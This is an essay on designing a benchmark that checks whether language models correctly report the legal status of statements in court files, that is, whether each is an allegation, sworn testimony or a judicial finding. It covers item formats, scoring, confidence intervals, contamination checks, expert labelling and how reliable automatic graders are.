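Presenting an accusation as a judicial finding can damage the reputation of someone who has had no chance to answer it in court. It can also lead investigators to stop collecting evidence on a question they believe a judge has settled, which can help the accused. For example, an investigator who took the *Musk* verdict as proof that OpenAI had kept its promises might drop an inquiry into a question that the trial left open.

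Calling everything an allegation also makes oversight harder. A regulator deciding whether to license a company needs to know whether a court has found that it broke the law. If every entry begins with "allegedly", the regulator can't tell a company with five findings against it from one that has faced five unsuccessful lawsuits. Famous companies may also attract more lawsuits, so a count of allegations may partly reflect how well known a company is.

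Reducing one type of error often increases the other. Suppose the researcher with 10,000 decisions tells the model to flag a finding only when the wording is unmistakable, which raises specificity to 99.5% but lowers sensitivity to 70%. The model now flags about 398 decisions, 350 of them correctly. False alarms fall from 475 to about 48, but missed findings rise from 25 to 150. The stricter setting is better for a list that someone will publish without further checks, and the looser one for an investigator who will read every flagged decision.

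### Safeguards

Readers can use page-level citations to check a statement quickly, but this catches invented testimony more reliably than upgrade errors, such as reporting a judge's remark as a finding. A citation to the January hearing would lead to the judge's real words about "plenty of evidence", and a hurried reader might accept them as a finding. It would help to also cite the page where the judge explains what she is deciding.

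A status field records the standing of each statement separately from its text, and labels of this kind sharply reduced unsupported assertions in the experiments outside law. An entry for the accusation against Altman might read:

In a 2023 memo, Ilya Sutskever wrote that Altman displayed a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever confirmed under oath on 11 May 2026 that he wrote it. Altman gave contrary testimony, and the May 2026 verdict did not decide this point. This information was last checked on 19 May 2026.

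The field also needs a value for facts that a judge only assumes. For decisions, it should record the question that the court answered. "OpenAI won" is accurate, but "the court decided that Musk sued too late" is much harder to misread. A model that fills in the field can still choose the wrong value, and the tidy format may make the mistake look more reliable.

A check for later rulings has to distinguish the filing of an appeal from its result. According to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI filed a notice of appeal in July 2026. The notice did not reverse the dismissal, so an accurate entry would describe the case as dismissed, with an appeal pending from the date of the notice. Headlines are unreliable for this check. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) has "appeals"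 in its title, but the article reports only that Musk announced he would appeal. Researchers can confirm whether an appeal was filed in the court's docket, its official list of filings.

Human review of every reported finding is the strongest of these protections against upgrade errors. In the example with 950 flagged decisions, a reviewer who read 24 an hour would finish in about 40 hours and could remove most of the 475 false alarms, though long opinions would take longer. The reviewer should see the whole order and any later rulings.

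The 25 findings that the model missed are among the 9,050 decisions it didn't flag, so reviewing only the flagged decisions can't recover them. A random sample of 500 unflagged decisions would contain only one or two of them on average. A project that needs to know about every finding against a particular company should have someone read all of that company's cases, including those the model didn't flag.

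## How to build a test of status tracking

No published benchmark appears to score allegation, sworn testimony and judicial finding separately across a whole case file. The closest in length is *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), which tested 12 models on summarising 100 US civil rights cases, with case files of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). It used a 26-item checklist to compare each summary with one written by a legal expert. The checklist separates the remedy a party asks for from what the court ordered, but it puts events and the evidence for them under a single item, "Factual Basis", so a summary could present an allegation as fact and still get credit.

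Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing status tracking, because they pair a client's version of each fact with the court's. But their models interview a simulated client rather than read a case file. In one task of *TriBench-Ko*, models explain what each piece of evidence in a newly filed case is meant to prove, before the court has made any findings.

A new test can borrow methods from these studies and several others, but its central part, the item format, would be new.

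### The item and its answer

Each item consists of a case file, a proposition and a date. The model receives the whole file, including documents from after that date, and has to give the proposition's status on that date. The proposition must contain no clue to its status, so it would read "Northfield knew of the fault in March 2022", not "Rivera's claim that Northfield knew".

The answer has five fields:

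- the speaker
- the type of statement, such as allegation, denial, admission, testimony or finding
- whether the speaker was under oath
- what the court did with the statement, such as assuming it for a motion or finding it proved or not proved
- whether the court's action still stands

Parts of this format have precedents. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) recommends recording the date, procedural posture and source status for every benchmark item. The paper is about whether legal authority supports a statement of law, but the same fields suit statements of fact. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of Polish public procurement appeals, recorded each allegation as current, withdrawn or accepted by the public body. The five fields together are an untested proposal.

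Here are five items from the Rivera file.

| Proposition | Date | Speaker | Type | Sworn | What the court did | Still stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield knew of the fault in March 2022 | 3 May 2023 | Rivera | Allegation | No | Assumed it in order to decide the motion | Yes, for that motion only |
| The engineer reported the fault to her manager in March 2022 | 8 February 2024 | The engineer | Testimony | Yes | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
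| The manager received no report of the fault in March 2022 | 8 February 2024 | The manager | Testimony | Yes | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Northfield knew of the fault only from June 2022 | 1 May 2024 | The trial judge | Finding | No | Found it proved | Yes |
| Northfield knew of the fault only from June 2022 | 21 March 2025 | The trial judge | Finding | No | Found it proved, but an appeal court vacated the finding | No |

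Often several people have asserted the same thing, as when Rivera pleaded the March report a year before the engineer swore to it. The answer key should list every such statement, but the main answer is the one that gave the proposition its highest standing up to the date. The last field shows whether the proposition has kept that standing. For scoring, only a finding still in force counts as a finding.

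The model also needs a way to answer that the file doesn't settle the matter, as often happens after a general verdict.

### Direct labelling

In the simplest form of the test, the researcher asks the model to fill in the five fields and cite a page for each. This form shows most clearly where an answer goes wrong. A model might correctly label a statement as sworn testimony but attribute it to the manager instead of the engineer, and a single overall grade would not show which field was wrong.

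Models will get some labels wrong because they misread the page. In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2024) gave models one or two pages of a real deposition and asked for the exact text of a numbered line. GPT-4 got 78 of 100 right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 80. Both models are old, and current ones may rarely fail at this. Still, a few lookup questions are easy to add, and they show whether a model that gives the wrong status could find the right line.

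Direct labelling can't show how a model behaves when the prompt doesn't mention status, because the labelling question itself draws attention to it. A model would also do well on most files if it simply called everything in a complaint an allegation and everything signed by a judge a finding.

### Matched pairs

Pairs of items that differ only in status expose models that answer correctly without tracking status. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) built such pairs from internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. An answer that cites the old standard is correct only for dates before the replacement. In a pilot, one open model objected to almost every citation of an old standard regardless of the date, so it caught the errors without checking whether the standard was current on that date.

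Shah and colleagues added two more safeguards. In their decoys, a newer document updates the older one but leaves it in force. A model gets credit for catching an error only if it gives the right reason, which is that the cited document had been replaced.

The last two Rivera items are a pair of this kind, since only the date differs. A decoy could use a different appeal ruling that sends back the amount of damages but leaves the June finding in place. A model that treats any successful appeal as cancelling every finding would get the decoy wrong.

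Other pairs require editing the file. The sentence "Northfield knew of the defective guard in March 2022" could appear in an order that takes the allegations as true and, in a second version of the file, in findings after a trial. Changing only the words about allegations would produce a ruling on a motion to dismiss that contains trial findings, which makes no legal sense, so the editor also has to change the document's title, date and references to evidence. *PROSE* (2026) has useful rules for this, written for pairs of guilty and innocent versions of the same criminal case. They allow a change to one element of the offence, require the writer to replace any sentence that conflicts with the change, and forbid new people or events.

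People should check the edits. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a model edited scientific papers to damage their reasoning. Human checkers judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the reasoning, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. If legal edits turn out similar, a researcher should expect to repair or discard at least one in five.

Each edited pair also needs a third version that rewords the deciding sentence without changing its meaning. If a model's answer changes for this version too, the model is reacting to wording rather than status. *LexFlip* (2026), which tests automatic scoring methods by changing single words in legal texts, lists the lack of such a control as a limitation.

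The researcher should count a pair as correct only if the model gets both items right. A model that labels anything signed by a judge as a finding would get one item right in each edited pair, so it would score 50% on individual items but 0% on pairs.

### Free summaries

A model may be able to identify a statement's status and still leave it out when writing. To test for this, the researcher asks the model for an ordinary summary of the case, with no mention of status in the prompt, then splits the summary into single claims and compares each with the answer key. Splitting text into claims is established practice, and Zhao and colleagues did it with their Canadian questions, but scoring each claim for status would be new.

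Each proposition in the key then has one of three results: the summary reports it with the right status, reports it with the wrong status, or leaves it out. Wrong statuses and omissions need to be counted separately. Cho and colleagues told their grading model to mark a fact as not included if it was missing, vague or had a changed legal meaning. That suited their question about which facts a summary contains, but in a status test it would count an upgrade error as an omission.

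Summaries will often omit propositions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the civil rights study, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3% on the checklist. A model can also avoid upgrade errors by leaving out everything in dispute. If a summary mentions 100 of 240 unproved propositions and presents ten of those 100 as findings, its upgrade rate is 10% among the propositions it mentions and 4.2% among all 240, so a report should give both figures.

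Labellers will need a rule for how far an attribution extends. In "Rivera alleges that the guard was faulty. Northfield knew in March", the second sentence might continue the allegation or state a fact. One workable rule is that an attribution covers later sentences only if the summary makes this clear, such as with the heading "Rivera's allegations". The researcher should publish the rule with the results, because labellers will count more upgrade errors in the same summaries under a stricter rule.

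### Long files

The fourth form tests whether a model still identifies a statement's status correctly when the words that determine it, such as "we take these allegations as true", are many pages away or in another document.

Published results suggest that models do worse on longer records. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues quoted a line from a deposition and asked where it was, GPT-4o gave the right location 88% of the time with one or two pages and 53% with 120 to 140 pages. In the civil rights study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell from 63.6% on the shortest cases to 47.9% on the longest, while its precision rose slightly. But the shortest and longest files came from different cases, and the experts' summaries were nearly three times as long for the longest ones, so the model may have missed more because there was more to report.

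To measure the effect of distance, the researcher should keep the case, the question and the total length the same and move only the deciding sentence, placing it beside the proposition, a page away or fifty pages away. A second set of versions would keep the distance fixed and add unrelated pages elsewhere in the file. Comparing the two sets would show whether a model fails because the deciding words are far away or because the file is long. Nobody seems to have tried this with legal status.

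The researcher also has to record how the software supplies the file. Dou and colleagues found that going through a case piece by piece and updating the checklist each time raised recall by an average of 28 points over the summaries of the five best models, but wrong entries tended to persist from one piece to the next. In the Rivera file, a note from the May 2023 order that "the court found March knowledge" might stay in the checklist even after the software reached the real findings.

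### A worked example of the scoring

Suppose a model labels 300 propositions, ten from each of 30 cases. On the dates in question, 60 of them are findings in force and 240 are not. The model upgrades 18 of the 240 to findings and downgrades six of the 60. It also makes six wrong-speaker errors, crediting testimony to the wrong witness.

| | Model reports a finding | Model reports something else | Total |
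|---|---|---|---|
| Finding in force | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Not a finding | 18 | 222 | 240 |
| Total | 72 | 228 | 300 |

The model makes 30 errors in total, so its accuracy is 90%. But only 54 of the 72 findings it reports (75%) are real, so a list of court findings taken from its output would be wrong about one entry in four.

upgrade rate = 18 / 240 = 7.5%

downgrade rate = 6 / 60 = 10%

Upgrades outnumber downgrades three to one, but the downgrade rate is higher, so a test report needs both counts and rates.

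An answer that is both an upgrade error and a wrong-speaker error should count once against accuracy and once in each error rate. No answer in this example has two errors.

The 7.5% is an estimate from a sample, and another 240 propositions would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

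Here p is the observed rate (0.075), n is the number of propositions (240), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 4.8% to 11.5%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The downgrade rate is based on only 60 propositions, so its interval is much wider, from 4.7% to 20.1%.

The Wilson method also gives sensible results when errors are rare. If the model had made no upgrade errors, the simplest textbook formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the model perfect. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.6%.

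### Why propositions from one case are not independent

The formula assumes that each proposition is independent evidence about the model, but propositions from the same case are not independent. If a model mistakes the May 2023 order for a set of findings, it may upgrade every allegation that the order repeats, so a single misreading could produce six upgrade errors.

Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent propositions the sample is worth:

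effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of propositions from each case, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a case, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). In the example, each case supplies an average of eight propositions that are not findings. If ρ were 0.3, the 240 propositions would be equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the interval for the upgrade rate would widen to 3.4–15.6%. The 0.3 is illustrative because nobody has measured ρ for this task.

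A researcher can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data. Xuan and colleagues used 1,000 resamples to show the uncertainty in their scores on Hong Kong judgments. For a status test, each resample should draw whole cases instead of single propositions, so that related errors stay together. With a fixed labelling budget, 60 cases with five propositions each would usually give a more precise result than 30 cases with ten.

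### Choosing cases a model does not already know

If a model's training data included the outcome of a famous lawsuit, the model can give the right status without using the file. Dou and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing mostly recent cases, with 83 of the 100 filed in 2025, but newer models may have been trained on material from that year. Recent cases can also be famous. In this set, 34 concerned the powers of presidents or governors and 21 concerned immigration, subjects that attract a lot of news coverage. Ordinary commercial disputes would be safer because they usually get less coverage.

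A simple check is to ask each question once without the file. If a model does much better than guessing on a case, the researcher should drop that case or report it separately.

Changing a detail gives a stronger check. Blair-Stanek and colleagues made small but meaningful edits to US statutes, such as altering a number or replacing "shall" with "may", then asked models to quote the edited text. GPT-4-turbo gave the original wording in 44 of 1,000 attempts, presumably from memory. A researcher could change the date in a finding from June to May throughout a court file and see which month the model gives. The researcher should also change the names, because otherwise the altered file would contain false statements about real people.

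A model cannot have memorized entirely invented files, and the researcher knows the right answer to every item. But invented files are likely to be too tidy. Real files contain bad scans, missing exhibits and orders that refer to motions only by docket number. Using about 20 recent real cases and ten invented ones, the researcher could compare results on the two.

Real pleadings are hard to get in some countries. *LexIssue* (2026) used GPT-4o to reconstruct claim and defence forms for Chinese civil cases from judges' descriptions of what the parties had argued, because too few originals could be found. Using such reconstructions would weaken a status test, since a complaint rebuilt from a judgment probably lacks anything the judge didn't think worth mentioning. US court files are easier to obtain. Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected more than 33,000 lines of deposition transcripts from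 the federal courts' public records system.

Rare cases need to be sampled deliberately, because a random set of propositions might include no vacated findings, default judgments or facts that a court treated as undisputed for one motion only. The researcher can include extra examples of each and then weight the results to match the usual mix in the records. The weighting is needed because the share of a model's reported findings that are correct depends on how common findings are.

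The test items should stay private. After Blair-Stanek and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 9,900 of their practice questions, its accuracy at quoting a numbered deposition line rose from 32% to 99%. A later model trained on published test items might likewise score higher without getting better at reading case files.

### Expert labelling and disagreement

At least two lawyers who know the court's procedure should label each item independently. Taranukhin and Shwartz advise publishing the agreement between labelers separately for each part of the answer. Two lawyers will probably agree almost every time on whether a statement was sworn, and less often on what the court did with it. A single average would hide that difference, as the overall kappa of about 0.8 does in the Hong Kong collection.

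Many projects save time by letting a model draft the labels. For Zhang and colleagues' test, a model first separated the parties' allegations from the facts the court accepted, and lawyers then corrected its work against the original opinion. Dou and colleagues' annotators also started from a model's draft when they labelled case summaries. In a status test, this could put the very errors being studied into the answer key, because a lawyer who sees "finding" filled in may accept it. The lawyers should label at least a sample from scratch so that the researcher can compare the two methods.

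Some disagreements have no correct resolution. A judge might write that she has "serious doubts" about the manager's account without ruling on it. One lawyer might call this a finding about credibility, while another might call it a passing remark. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend preserving disagreement about unsettled law instead of forcing a consensus. Similarly, the answer key could accept either label for disputed items and score these items separately, so that readers can see whether they affect the ranking of models.

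The work is slow but feasible. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a benchmark of 250 questions in a narrow area of law would take 125 to 250 expert hours, or 30 to 60 minutes a question. At that rate, 300 propositions would take 150 to 300 hours. The estimate comes from a pilot with only six questions. Long case files would add reading time, though one reading can serve ten propositions from the same case.

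### Checking the automatic grader

Ordinary software can score direct labels and matched pairs, but free-form summaries need a reader. Researchers usually use another language model, which can fail in the same way as the model it grades.

Shah and colleagues show how this could happen with vacated findings. They asked four models to check whether an answer cited a replaced standard. Sometimes the models had only the texts of both documents, and sometimes they also had a record of replacements with half its entries deleted. The table shows how many errors each model caught out of the 24 whose entries had been deleted.

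| Grading model | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every model did worse with the extra information, apparently because the models relied on a record that listed the old document as still in force. When warned that the record was incomplete, all the models except Gemma recovered most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also increased. A grader with a list of rulings that omits the March 2025 appeal might likewise accept the June finding as current. The grader should therefore have the experts' answer key, and someone should check that the key includes every later ruling.

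A strong model isn't necessarily a good grader. Dou and colleagues tested several models against human annotators on one kind of checklist comparison. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 56.7% of the time, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B agreed 74.0% of the time. The test used only 50 pairs of answers, so part of the gap may be due to chance. In all, the team spent 160 hours collecting human judgments to check its graders.

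Zhang and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies, and no model graded another from its own company. A status test could do the same, but it would need its own comparison with experts, because Zhang and colleagues' comparison did not cover facts.

A researcher can check the grader by planting errors. The researcher takes 100 summary sentences that state the correct status and removes the attribution from 50 of them, so that "Rivera alleges that the firm knew" becomes "The firm knew". The grader should flag those 50 and accept the others.

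People should also read a sample of the real sentences the grader accepted, as well as the ones it flagged, because Zhao and colleagues' hand check shows only that many flags were wrong, not how many errors the grader missed. Suppose the grader accepts 960 sentences and a lawyer finds two upgrade errors in a random 200 of them. About ten of the 960 would contain an error the grader missed. If it had correctly flagged 20, the true total would be about 30.

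### More than one legal system

The answer fields use categories from US civil procedure, and some would not fit other legal systems. In the Polish procurement appeals, the public body can accept an allegation, which settles the point without a decision from the appeal board. The nearest US equivalent is an admission in the defendant's answer. If a country's courts usually hear witnesses without an oath, a reader could learn little from the "sworn" field about how much weight a witness's evidence carries.

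Taranukhin and Shwartz propose giving each legal system its own list of statuses, which local experts would connect to a few general features such as the type of source and its binding force. The status test could follow this approach by keeping its five general fields everywhere and letting local lawyers decide which values each field can take. Results should be kept separate for each country, because a lower score in Poland than in the United States might mean that the model knows less about Polish procedure, or that the Polish files were harder.

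### A baseline of human readers

An upgrade rate of 7.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same error. Blair-Stanek and colleagues assumed that people would score close to 100% on their lookup questions but did not measure it. The same assumption would be risky for status. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how models change the certainty of text they rewrite, cites earlier research in which press releases and news reports did not faithfully preserve words that express doubt.

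The human baseline must come from readers other than the lawyers who wrote the answer key, because agreement among those lawyers measures how consistent the labels are, not how well someone new to the files would do. A useful baseline would include practising lawyers, paralegals and people without legal training who read court records for work, such as journalists. Each would answer the same questions from the same files, and the researcher would record how long they took. They should also write some of the free summaries, which the grader would score without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

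The time human readers are given will affect how they compare with the model. The experts who write summaries for the website that supplied the civil rights cases spend one to four hours on each, while a reporter on a deadline may have twenty minutes. Testing people under both conditions would show whether a model that is more accurate than hurried readers is also more accurate than careful ones.
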